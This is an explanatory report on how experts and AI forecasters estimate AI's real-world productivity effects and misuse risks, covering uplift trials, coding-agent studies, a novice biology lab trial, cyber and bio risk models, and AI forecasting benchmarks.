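A later METR study used Anthropic's internal data. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of this acceleration to the use of AI, but called that figure very uncertain.

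In informal polls, Anthropic's employees had given much higher estimates, saying the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, partly because people had answered with little effort. Even if one programmer did work 12 times as fast, the company might speed up far less, because it would still have to wait for computing power and for slower parts of the work. Outsiders can't easily check METR's figure either, because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the report, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful.

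Other companies show a similar gap between individual work and final results. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools made coding more productive, but the gains didn't fully carry through to the software the firms produced. With *agents*, which can carry out many steps of a task on their own, the bottleneck was code review, in which colleagues check changes before adding them to the product. According to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*, the study found that firms produced 30% more lines of code after introducing agents, but a change took 49% longer to get from submission to approval, and the number of completed tasks and features didn't rise significantly. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes another study in which developers with AI wrote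 much more code without releasing as much new software.

Suppose a feature takes 100 hours of work, with 40 for coding, 20 for review and 40 for everything else. If AI halves the coding time but the extra code increases review time from 20 hours to 30, the total falls to 90 hours. An expert who correctly predicted that coding would be twice as fast could easily have expected a total saving of much more than 10%.

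### Novices in a biology laboratory

The other trial with expert forecasts tested whether chatbots could help people with little training do difficult laboratory work. This matters because someone might use the same skills to make a dangerous virus. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in a laboratory. Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials they needed.

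The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks: keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. With AI, 4 of 77 people did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 without it (6.6%).

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results before anyone knew them. The table shows the median forecasts that Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The last column is the second figure divided by the first.

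| | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' forecasts fell between those of the other two groups. All three groups overestimated how often participants with AI would succeed. If the true chance of success had been 27%, the probability of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been about one in a million. Even at the superforecasters' 16%, it would have been about 0.4%.

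The virologists' forecasts of both success rates were the least accurate, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. But they also expected the smallest relative benefit from AI, and that forecast may have been the closest. Hong and colleagues combined results from all the tasks and estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. This is much closer to the virologists' ratio of 1.3 than to the superforecasters' 2.0, although the range includes both. The differences between the groups' forecasts could also be due to chance, since only 17 virologists took part.

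The trial is strong evidence that the forecasters overrated the novices, but much weaker evidence that they overrated AI, because with only nine successes in total it would probably have missed even a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues, who ran the trial, also expected more successes than occurred. They had planned it on the assumption that 18.8% of novices would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it.

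Some results also suggested that AI helped a little. In the cell task, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a difference just short of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also broke the later tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

The forecasters had good reason to expect more. In a post for METR (2026), one of the people who ran the trial recalls that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virologists at solving laboratory problems in their own specialities. But an expert had written the questions for that test, whereas a novice has to notice that something is wrong, describe it properly and recognise a bad answer. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model, and both groups said that YouTube had helped them most.

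The METR post also warns that trials like this one can underestimate AI, because participants may need longer to learn to use it and other companies may later build better tools around the same models. AI also changes faster than trials can be completed, and four new leading models came out during this one.

### Rating jobs one task at a time

Nobody can run a trial for every job, so researchers often ask people to judge from a description whether AI could help with each task. The best-known example is *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), by Eloundou, Manning and colleagues. People and OpenAI's GPT-4 separately rated tasks from a US government list of occupations. A task counted as *exposed* if a language model could cut the time it takes by at least half without making the result worse. Tasks that would also need extra software, which could be built around the model, went in a separate category. The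 paper estimated that about 80% of US workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and about 19% had at least half.

Exposure ratings are general claims about capability, like the OECD's ratings of exam questions, and raters face a similar difficulty. Someone who reads "modify existing software to correct errors" doesn't know whether the software is a student's project or a million lines of code that the programmer has worked on for five years. Programming was among the skills most associated with exposure, yet METR's programmers took longer with AI on large projects they knew well. The OECD's newer exposure measure also doesn't involve timing people at work.

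Exposure also doesn't show how much people will use AI. By March 2026, 95% of the companies in Chen and Stratton's sample had adopted coding agents, according to UA.News, but agents had submitted only 10.8% of the proposed code changes. The 10.8% figure understates the use of AI, since programmers also use it on changes they submit themselves. Still, nearly every firm in an exposed industry can adopt a tool and leave most of the final responsibility to people.

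Tests on paid work are more direct, but their results depend heavily on which work they include. For GDPval, OpenAI asked experienced professionals in 44 occupations to write tasks based on their own jobs. Other professionals compared the AI's work with a person's without knowing which was which. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 matched or beat the professional in 70.9% of comparisons. The Remote Labor Index, by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, uses whole freelance projects, including animation, architecture and video games. When the index came out in October 2025, the best AI agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects.

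These scores are from late 2025, and newer models may do much better. The scores differ because most GDPval tasks require a document, spreadsheet or presentation and come with the files needed to make it, while a freelance project can involve many files and several kinds of software, and one serious mistake can ruin the result. An expert who said in 2025 that AI could do professional work would have looked right on GDPval and badly wrong on the freelance projects.

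Neither test checks the exposure ratings, because neither measures how much time AI saves people. An AI system that fails to finish a project may still halve the time a person needs for it. An excellent AI-written report may save no time if a manager has to check every number. To check the ratings, researchers would have to time people doing the same kind of task with and without AI, as METR did.

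### Why a few good answers can mislead

Experts and ordinary users both have to infer what an AI system can do from a few examples. This kind of inference is usually right about people. Someone who can solve a difficult equation can almost certainly add up a shopping bill, but the same inference can fail with a language model.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected about 19,000 examples of how people changed their beliefs about where a model would succeed after seeing what it got right or wrong. The examples covered 79 tasks from two benchmarks. People generalised consistently enough for a computer program to predict how they would do it, but the models' successes often didn't follow the pattern people expected. As a result, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose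 to give them, especially when mistakes had serious consequences.

It may seem impossible for a better model to give worse results, but a made-up example shows how it can happen:

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks people trust it with, out of 100 | 60 | 100 |
| Right answers | 57 | 85 |
| Mistakes | 3 | 15 |
| Total value if a mistake costs 1 | 54 | 70 |
| Total value if a mistake costs 10 | 27 | −65 |

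The weaker model makes obvious mistakes, so people learn not to use it for the 40 tasks it does badly. The stronger model impresses them, so they use it for everything, including the tasks it still fails. Each right answer earns 1 point. The stronger model is still more useful when mistakes lose few points, but people would have been better off with the weaker one when each mistake loses 10.

The study looked at people in general and used models that are now old, so it doesn't show how far AI experts make the same error today. But the forecasters in the biology trial could have made a similar error. A human virologist who outperformed 94% of her colleagues at solving laboratory problems would probably help a beginner a great deal, because she would also notice what the beginner had forgotten to ask.

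### Do experts overrate practical effects?

In both trials, the experts expected too much of AI, but most recent forecasts of benchmark scores have been too low. This may be because experts underestimate how quickly scores will rise but overestimate what a given score means for everyday work. Someone who made both mistakes might still get a long-range economic forecast right, because the errors would partly cancel out.

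Two trials are too few to establish this, however. Both mainly tested models from the first eight months of 2025, and much of the error in the biology forecasts was about novices. The experts' optimism may also have little to do with AI. Hong and colleagues cite research showing that forecasters tend to overestimate treatment effects in social science experiments, so the experts might have been just as wrong about a trial of a new textbook.

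Other forecasts of practical effects don't fit the pattern. Most forecasters were right about employment, and the AI Digest group badly underestimated AI companies' revenue. Revenue isn't the same as uplift, since customers may pay for tools that don't save them time, but the error shows that experts can also underestimate AI's effects outside the laboratory.

In a better test, the same experts would predict both a model's benchmark score and its effect in a trial of similar work, across many trials. The biology forecasters have already made predictions for a repeat of their trial. After learning the first result, they gave a median forecast that 7% of novices with AI would succeed in 2026, rising to 11% by 2030. They may have learned how hard the work is for beginners, or they may now expect too little from better models.

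## How can expert judgement turn test results into estimates of risk?

Uplift trials are closer to real life than benchmarks, but even a trial doesn't show how likely AI is to cause serious harm. In some industries, safety rules limit the probability of serious harm. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of US aviation, where a fault that would prevent an aircraft from flying and landing safely must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. AI companies usually set limits on what a model can do instead, because they can test that before release. Some researchers try to connect a model's capabilities to the probability of harm using *risk models*. They split a harmful event into steps and ask experts how a given test result would change the chance of each step.

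### Why isn't a test score a probability of harm?

A model that solves 80% of the problems in a computer-security benchmark won't make 80% of attacks succeed. The harm also depends on how many people try, how good the defences are and how much damage a successful attack does. A simple risk model combines these:

*expected harm per year = N × p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × D*

*N* is the number of attempts in a year, and *D* is the average damage from a successful one. Each of the three probabilities is the chance that the attacker completes one step, assuming they have completed the steps before it.

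The numbers in this example are invented. In the last column, attackers can use a model that solves a benchmark problem called X.

| | Without AI | With a model that solves X |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 10 | 15 |
| Chance of completing step 1 | 40% | 40% |
| Chance of completing step 2 | 10% | 30% |
| Chance of completing step 3 | 50% | 60% |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 2% | 7.2% |
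| Expected successes per year | 0.2 | 1.08 |
| Expected damage at €10 million per success | €2 million | €10.8 million |

The three increases multiply (1.5 × 3 × 1.2), so the expected damage becomes 5.4 times as high, although no single estimate more than triples. An expert who judged the whole attack at once could easily miss this. Separating the steps also shows where AI could raise the risk most. Perfect help with step 1 could raise it only 2.5 times, since attackers already complete that step 40% of the time, while perfect help with step 2 could raise it tenfold.

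To fill in the last column, the organisers ask experts to assume that X is the hardest problem a model can solve, and to estimate the chance of completing each step with that model's help. They repeat this for easier and harder problems. When a new model comes out, testers find the hardest problem it can solve, and anyone can look up the matching estimates without consulting the experts again.

### Two groups of experts and the same hacking problems

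In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) tried this for one step of a cyberattack, in which a criminal group creates malicious software and gets it running inside a large company. They chose five of the 40 problems in Cybench, a benchmark taken from hacking competitions. Cybench records how long the fastest human team needed for each problem, a rough measure of difficulty. The times for the five problems ranged from 7 minutes to five and a half hours.

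The organisers invited 20 specialists in AI and computer security. Eleven accepted, but two couldn't attend and two had to leave halfway, so seven stayed to the end of the two-hour online workshop. The organisers split the participants into two groups so that everyone could speak, and put colleagues in different groups. They told both groups that the criminals would succeed 25% of the time without a language model, a figure from professional forecasters in another study.

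The workshop followed the IDEA protocol, with 15 minutes for each problem, including five for discussion. The table shows each group's average final answers, calculated from the individual estimates that Murray and colleagues published.

| Fastest human time for the hardest problem the model can solve | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 27% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% |
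| 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% |

The published list has no answers from two experts for the three harder problems, so those averages come from three people in Group A and two in Group B. Murray and colleagues summarise the results as a 30–35% chance of success with the models of the time and 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest problems in Cybench.

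For the hardest problem, the three members of Group A answered 70%, 70% and 75%, and both members of Group B answered 38%. If the organisers had held only one of these meetings, they would have seen nearly complete agreement and could have mistaken it for accuracy, as can happen with Delphi.

Both groups had been told to assume the same AI capability, so they weren't disagreeing about what AI could do. Group A thought many criminals have limited skills and would benefit greatly from a model that could solve such hard problems. Group B thought competition problems are neat and separate, while real attacks are messy. They also thought few criminals know how to use a model well. One member of Group B wrote that the discussion had made them focus less on how hard the problem was and more on whether it resembled a real network.

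More benchmark results would not settle that argument. The groups were one point apart on the easiest problem and 34 points apart on the hardest, so their disagreement matters more as models improve. By the end of 2025, the best system could solve 82% of Cybench. If those were the easiest 33 of the 40 problems, the hardest of them would be almost as difficult as the last one in the table. The criminals' chance of success would then be about 60–70% based on Group A's answers, and 33–38% based on Group B's. Murray and colleagues suggest measuring uplift directly, as researchers did in the novice biology trial, because experts would then have less to infer.

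The questions could also have been clearer. Experts didn't know whether the model could solve a problem every time or only once in several attempts, how strong the company's defences were, or how long the criminals had. Some felt pushed to raise their estimates with each problem because the problems came in order of difficulty. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) describes a repeat of the exercise with language models in place of the experts.

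### From one step to a whole attack

Murray, Barrett and colleagues published a fuller method in December 2025, which covers a complete scenario from the number of attackers to the damage. Combining every kind of attacker, target and method in their lists for cyberattacks would give 560 scenarios, so they first choose a few that are plausible and representative. They then estimate every number in each scenario as it would be without AI, using past incidents where they can.

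An outside expert reviews these starting estimates. To test whether this review catches mistakes, Murray and colleagues secretly changed three of the 12 probabilities they sent to one reviewer, along with the reasons given for them. He objected to all three, which is a good sign that he was reading carefully. But the test involved only one person, and a reviewer can catch a planted error without knowing the right value.

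The experts then estimate how AI would change each number, for about five levels of benchmark difficulty. The instructions now define "the hardest problem a model can solve" as the hardest one it solves more than nine times out of ten, which settles a question from the earlier workshop. For each number, experts give the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies between the two extremes. They skip some numbers that AI could hardly change, such as the success rate for a step that attackers already complete more than 85% of the time.

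Building one risk model can still take up to a month of part-time work from people who know both AI and the field at risk. Running a benchmark on a new AI system is much faster, so it matters that the experts' estimates can be reused.

Attackers may also have more than one way to complete a step. If the routes are independent and any of them would be enough, the chance that at least one works is

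*P = 1 − (1 − P₁) × (1 − P₂) × …*

If two routes work 20% and 30% of the time, *P* is 44%. It is less than 50% because sometimes both routes would work. The calculation includes only the routes that somebody thought of, so an unexpected one would make the true chance higher.

A computer combines the experts' estimates by *Monte Carlo simulation*. It picks one expert at random, draws a value for each quantity from that expert's ranges, and calculates the resulting harm. Repeating this many times estimates the probability that the harm exceeds any chosen amount, such as $1 billion a year. Regulators could compare that probability with a limit, as they do in aviation.

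### What the workshop participants doubted

Jackson and colleagues describe a workshop in which 22 experts examined this method and a competing one. Murray and Papadatos helped write the workshop report, so some of the objections come from people who built the method and want it to succeed.

One objection to multiplying the average estimates for each step is that an AI's abilities at different steps are linked. Suppose there is an even chance that a new model is good at attacks in general. If it is, attackers will complete each of three steps 50% of the time, and if it isn't, 10% of the time. The average for each step is 30%, and multiplying the three averages gives a 2.7% chance of completing them all. But in this example a model that is good at one step is good at all of them, so the chance of completing all three is 12.5% if the model is good and 0.1% if it isn't. The average of those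 is 6.3%, more than twice as high.

Murray and colleagues' simulation takes all the values in each run from one expert. This keeps part of the link between those values, since an expert who thinks AI will help a lot with one step may think so about the others too. The simulation doesn't capture the links between one expert's own uncertainties. Modelling every link would be a lot of work, because experts would also have to estimate the link between each pair of numbers, and ten numbers form 45 pairs.

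Risk models also usually assume that defences stay the same. In the invented example, AI made step 2 three times as easy. A company that noticed this might strengthen its defences at step 3 and cut the attackers' chance of success there from 60% to 30%, which would halve the expected damage. Modellers can include such reactions in the model, which requires more estimates, or update the model often, which requires people and money the field may not have.

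Some participants thought that current methods give only a lower limit on the total risk, because they cover few of the many possible scenarios. This is true only if the estimates for those few scenarios aren't too high. A lower limit can help a government decide where to spend money on defence, but it can't show that a model is safe.

The average can also hide rare disasters. If 999 attacks in a thousand cost €1 million each and one costs €1 billion, the average is about €2 million, half of it from that one attack. Murray and colleagues say their method probably underestimates risk in such cases, because their experts estimate the average damage but not how much it varies. They recommend modelling extreme events separately.

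Each step added to a risk model requires another estimate, and if the experts have little evidence for it, the final figure may look more precise without being more accurate. Participants also worried that nobody can check the whole model against events. Insurers can compare a flood model with records of past floods, but the AI disasters that these models describe haven't happened.

Jackson and colleagues suggest building several models of the same risk and comparing them. One model might give a yearly damage of €10 million and another €50 million, but if both show that strengthening step 2 would help most, a company has good reason to start there. A regulator who had set a limit of €20 million, however, couldn't tell from the two models whether the risk was above it. Researchers can also check parts of a model, for instance by comparing the experts' estimate for one step with the result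 of an uplift trial.

### The 2025 study of biological risk

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, experts judged the final risk directly, skipping the separate steps. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 superforecasters, how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. Of the 46 experts, 78% had a doctorate and 27 said they knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

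Participants then gave conditional forecasts for 13 scenarios in which AI had reached a certain capability. In one scenario, AI had matched the best of five teams of virologists by early 2026 on the Virology Capabilities Test, in which people or models try to work out what went wrong in virology experiments. In other questions, participants estimated how much safeguards would help if AI had enabled many non-experts to do a difficult piece of laboratory work.

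| Assumption | Median expert's estimate of the risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on the test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to do the laboratory work | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The superforecasters gave similar answers. The safeguards included protecting models against misuse, keeping the most advanced models under their developers' control, and requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

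The test result raised the estimate slightly more than the laboratory scenario did, which is odd because helping half of all non-experts do the real work seems a much greater change than answering questions about it as well as a good team. The gap is small and may be due to chance, but the experts may also have taken the test result as a sign that AI had gained many other abilities.

Participants also estimated when AI would reach these capabilities. Most dates fell between 2030 and 2040, and the median participant expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. The institute then worked with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, to compare AI with teams of virologists on the test. OpenAI's o3 had already matched the best team by April 2025. AI had probably also reached another of the 13 capabilities, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

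### How much should the test result change the estimate?

The experts' answers can be combined with the test result by the *law of total probability*. Write *H* for the epidemic and *C* for AI matching the virologists by early 2026. Then

*P(H) = P(H | C) × P(C) + P(H | not C) × (1 − P(C))*

where *P(H | C)* means the probability of the epidemic if AI has matched the virologists.

Take an expert who gives the same answers as the median, 0.3% for *P(H)* and 1.5% for *P(H | C)*, and suppose she gives *C* a 10% chance. This 10% is invented. The equation becomes

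0.3% = 1.5% × 0.1 + *P(H | not C)* × 0.9,

so *P(H | not C)* is about 0.17%. Her 0.3% is an average of a high risk that she thinks unlikely to apply and a low risk that she thinks likely.

Her answers are also consistent only if she thinks *C* is at most 20% likely. At any higher probability, the first part of the sum would exceed 0.3%, and the risk without *C* would have to be negative. The median answers therefore fit a panel that thought the capability was unlikely to arrive so soon, which their dates also imply. However, medians don't have to satisfy the equation exactly, because the median answers to different questions can come from different people.

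Once the test shows that *C* has happened, *P(C)* becomes 1 and her estimate rises from 0.3% to 1.5%. If she suspects that the comparison was flawed, perhaps because the model had seen similar questions during training, she might be only 80% sure of *C*. Her estimate would then be

1.5% × 0.8 + 0.17% × 0.2 = 1.2%.

The test result is evidence only about whether *C* is true. The estimate that the risk is 1.5% if *C* is true is still an expert judgement that nobody has checked. The experts' mistake about the date may be a reason to lower that figure. Someone who expects AI to match virologists in the 2030s may imagine a model that can also plan projects and guide a beginner through months of work. Models reached the score much sooner, perhaps without those other abilities, so the score may imply less risk than the experts assumed.

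The risk also depends on safeguards, which the median expert thought would reduce it from 1.25% to 0.4% in the laboratory scenario. If companies and governments introduce them as AI improves, the overall risk could stay close to 0.3% even though the test result is correct.

### Did later forecasts rise?

The Forecasting Research Institute asked about a similar outbreak when it surveyed the 77 forecasters for the novice biology trial. That work began in August 2025 or later, several months after o3 matched the virologists. Parry and colleagues report that the median forecast for 2028 was still 0.3%, although the new definition was slightly broader and also included outbreaks that cost at least $1 trillion.

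The two panels had different members, so the comparison doesn't show that anyone ignored the test. Some forecasters may not have heard about the result, and others may have thought it less important than the first panel had. Still, a reader who applied the equation to the first study would have expected a figure closer to 1.5%. The middle half of the forecasts also spanned a 200-fold range, from 0.005% to 1%.

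The trial result had a small effect on the estimates. Of the 65 people who answered again after learning that AI had not measurably helped the novices, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

The institute also asked the forecasters to suppose that a repeat of the trial in 2026 found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and only 5% without it. Their median forecast rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, so a fivefold increase in laboratory success only roughly doubled the forecast risk. This would make sense if the forecasters thought most of the risk came from people who don't need AI's help, or that would-be attackers would still face other obstacles.

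*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses historical cases and expert judgement to estimate a narrower risk, that of an epidemic caused by a terrorist acting alone. If AI increased the share of science undergraduates who can do certain difficult virus work by ten percentage points, and a study of the practical side of an attack also found a significant effect, the yearly probability might rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. The report equates this to about 10,000 expected deaths a year. If the 10,000 refers to the increase of half a percentage point, each epidemic would kill two million people on average. The result therefore depends as much on how deadly an epidemic would be as on what AI can do. Experts and forecasters who reviewed the report gave similar median estimates, but all were very uncertain.

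### What the EU Code asks developers for

Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, developers of the most advanced models should evaluate each model and also gather information that doesn't depend on that model, for which they can use expert panels and forecasts.

The invented three-step attack shows why a developer needs both expert judgement and tests. Several developers could share information on the number of attempts without AI and the usual strength of defences, along with the experts' estimates of what a model that solves problem X would change. This information is the same whichever company's model is being assessed, and the developers could update it once a year. But only a test can show whether a particular model solves problem X, and each developer has to repeat it for every new model.

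According to Jackson and colleagues, the Code also asks developers to model and estimate risks to society with "state of the art" methods, but it doesn't define these methods and researchers don't agree on what they are. A developer could reasonably choose the method of Murray and colleagues, a different kind of risk model or a panel like the Forecasting Research Institute's, and each might produce a different estimate of risk for the same AI model.

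Some laws also define the risks by the harm they could cause. California's SB 53 requires developers to assess risks that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage.

Some workshop participants wanted developers to build the first risk models and independent evaluators to challenge those models using their own information. Developers know their AI systems best, but they benefit from low risk estimates. Participants also warned against letting the same organisation advise a developer and later audit its work. Evaluators would need to see the assumptions behind each estimate, because they can't tell from the final percentage whether the developer's experts reasoned like Group A or Group B.

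## Can language models stand in for human experts?

A risk model may need dozens of estimates, and human panels are slow to produce them. According to *Scalable Delphi*, a three-round Delphi study usually takes three to four months, and experts may charge several hundred dollars an hour. A study of accident risks at five US nuclear plants, published in 1990, needed several hundred experts and took years. AI improves so quickly that a panel's answers could be out of date by the time the study ends, and organisers can rarely afford to bring everyone back.

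People who know both AI and the field at risk are also scarce, so participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe suggested using language models to replace or supplement human experts.

### A Delphi study without people

In *Scalable Delphi*, Tobias Lorenz and Mario Fritz use language models for every role in a Delphi study:

1. The organisers write down the quantity they want and the evidence about it. They might ask for the chance that criminals can create working malicious software with the help of a model that solves a certain hacking problem.
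2. They write five *personas*, which are descriptions of imaginary experts. One has spent ten years detecting attacks on company networks, and another is a former intelligence analyst who reasons from how attackers have behaved in the past.
3. For each persona, a language model produces an estimate, a plausible range and written reasons.
4. As in an ordinary Delphi study, the personas revise their estimates after an anonymous summary. A language model writes it and includes the main arguments for higher and lower values.
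5. The organisers take the mean of the final estimates, or the median if a few are very high or low.

The organisers can later repeat the whole study with one thing changed. Lorenz and Fritz did this with a 2019 study in which 22 specialists had estimated how much melting ice sheets would raise sea levels. When they added observations published after that study, the median estimates from OpenAI's GPT-5.1 fell by 11% to 28%.

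### How Lorenz and Fritz checked the estimates

Nobody knows the true chance that a criminal group will succeed, so Lorenz and Fritz first tested their panels on similar numbers whose true values were known. They took three computer-security benchmarks, held back one AI agent's score, and asked the panel to estimate it from the other agents' scores. Estimates from GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 had correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 with the real scores (0.87 to 0.95 in the paper's first version, from February 2026). The average error was about five percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 for always guessing the average of the other scores.

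These are good results, but this test used only one round of answers, so it doesn't show that the Delphi rounds improve the estimates. Part of the correlation was also easy to get, because one of the benchmarks, BountyBench, has separate scores for finding, exploiting and repairing software flaws, and agents do much better at some of these than at others. Within a single type of task, the average correlation was only 0.71. On another benchmark, CyberGym, the estimates were furthest off when the missing agent was better than all those the panel had information about, as would be the case for anyone assessing a new and more capable model.

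The second check tested whether the estimates depended on the evidence. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and the benchmark, the correlation dropped from 0.97 to −0.22 on Cybench and from 0.92 to −0.40 on CyberGym. Negative values can arise because, without names, a sensible guess is close to the average of the remaining scores, and removing a high score lowers that average. The panels had therefore been using information about particular AI systems, as a human expert would.

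The third check compared the panels with people, including the two groups of experts who had estimated how likely criminals were to succeed using AI models that could solve increasingly difficult hacking problems. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from Group A's by 5 points on average, while the two human groups differed from each other by 16.6. Opus 4.1's estimates differed from Group A's by 12.8 points and were usually higher.

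Agreement with a human panel is evidence that the model can interpret the question correctly and give an answer that informed people find reasonable. It is weak evidence that the answer is right, because nobody has checked the human answers either. In this case, if GPT-5.1's answer was 5 points from Group A's, it must also have been at least 11.6 points from that of Group B, whose members doubted that competition problems resemble real attacks.

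### The group that SaferAI's simulated experts did not match

SaferAI, where Murray and colleagues developed their risk models, ran its own simulated experts and got a similar result. The simulated experts' estimates were close to those of one human group but not the other. A company that consulted only the simulated experts would have missed the other group's view.

The gap between human and simulated experts was larger for a complete attack. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) compares the two groups on a ransomware scenario, in which criminals lock a smaller company's files and demand payment. At both levels of AI capability, the human experts' answers implied a much larger increase in total risk than the simulated experts' answers did, sometimes more than ten times as large.

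Small differences between human and simulated experts' estimates can multiply into a large gap. If a risk model multiplies ten quantities and the human estimates are 26% higher for each, the human total is ten times as high. But the human experts also gave more weight to very large losses, which pulled their average above the middle half of the results. Simulated experts may miss these extreme views even when their typical answer is close to the human one.

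### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

Other researchers ask AI models directly about the final risk. On 11 September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* introduced the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a public dashboard of forecasts by four models: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5. The institute chose the models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, with no more than one from each family, and reports the median of their answers. The main questions are about catastrophes that kill at least a tenth of the world's population. The institute had asked its human LEAP panel similar questions in May and June.

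| Catastrophe | AIRO models | LEAP experts |
|---|---|---|
| Caused by AI, by 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| Caused by AI, by 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| Caused by AI, by 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |
| From any cause, by 2050 | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| From any cause, by 2100 | 19% | 10% |

The median hides a lot of disagreement. For an AI catastrophe by 2050, Opus 5 gave 1.5% and GPT-6 Astra 7.5%.

AIRO can update its forecasts far more often than a human panel could, and it covers many more dates and levels of harm. To link risk to AI progress, each model forecasts the highest score on the capabilities index six months ahead, then forecasts the risks if that score turns out higher or lower than expected. Under an assumption of faster progress, set at the 75th percentile of the models' own forecasts, the estimated risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42.

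### Have AI forecasters caught up with the best people?

The Forecasting Research Institute takes such forecasts seriously mainly because of ForecastBench results, from which it concluded in July 2026 that AI had probably caught up with superforecasters. It found no statistically significant difference between the superforecasters and systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind. If the Google DeepMind system were really as accurate as the superforecasters, a gap at least as large as the one observed would occur about 14% of the time, so the result is consistent with equal accuracy but doesn't prove it.

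Good Judgment, which sells forecasts by superforecasters, had been objecting to such comparisons since the winter. On 23 February 2026, when superforecasters were still ahead of AI on ForecastBench, the institute reported that the median superforecaster expected AI to beat their score by 2028. In reply, Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* pointed out that many of those forecasters thought the milestone would mean little. They objected that the human forecasts were old and that many questions were about subjects like weather and share prices, where quick access to data helps a lot. The institute also tested new AI systems every two weeks, so one of them might eventually win by luck.

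Superforecasters had lost their clear lead over AI systems by July, but Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argued that the comparison was still unfair. The superforecasters had worked mostly alone in 2024 and had hardly updated their forecasts, although they normally do better in teams. The AI systems could also copy prediction markets, because ForecastBench takes some questions from them and shows the systems the current market price. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices.

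The last objection applies to people too. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, compared market prices with the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by 11 August. None beat the prices by more than luck could explain, given how many forecasters there were. The two that came closest were a Cassi AI system and the superforecasters' median. These market questions therefore can't show whether either adds much to market prices.

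A contest with live human opponents avoids the problem of old forecasts. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that on 5 September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and that others came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. Luck matters in a single contest. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) compares such results to exhibition matches, although its author works with an AI forecasting company.

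Metaculus also runs contests between bots and professional forecasters it has selected. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that the professionals did better in all four quarterly contests from mid-2024 to mid-2025, though one of the gaps could have been due to chance. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would overtake these professionals by mid-2027. The best AI systems are probably now about as accurate as a very good individual forecaster on short-term questions. No contest has yet shown that they can beat a team of superforecasters who discuss and update their forecasts.

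### A weakness on "if" questions

Risk models depend on conditional forecasts, such as the chance that an attack succeeds if criminals have a certain AI model. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The institute's experts thought that AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions in 2026. They were preparing a new test but would not guess how AI compared with an average intelligent person. *Reasoning Under Uncertainty* (2025) also found that models did worse on conditional problems, in a narrower test that supplied probability distributions in the prompt.

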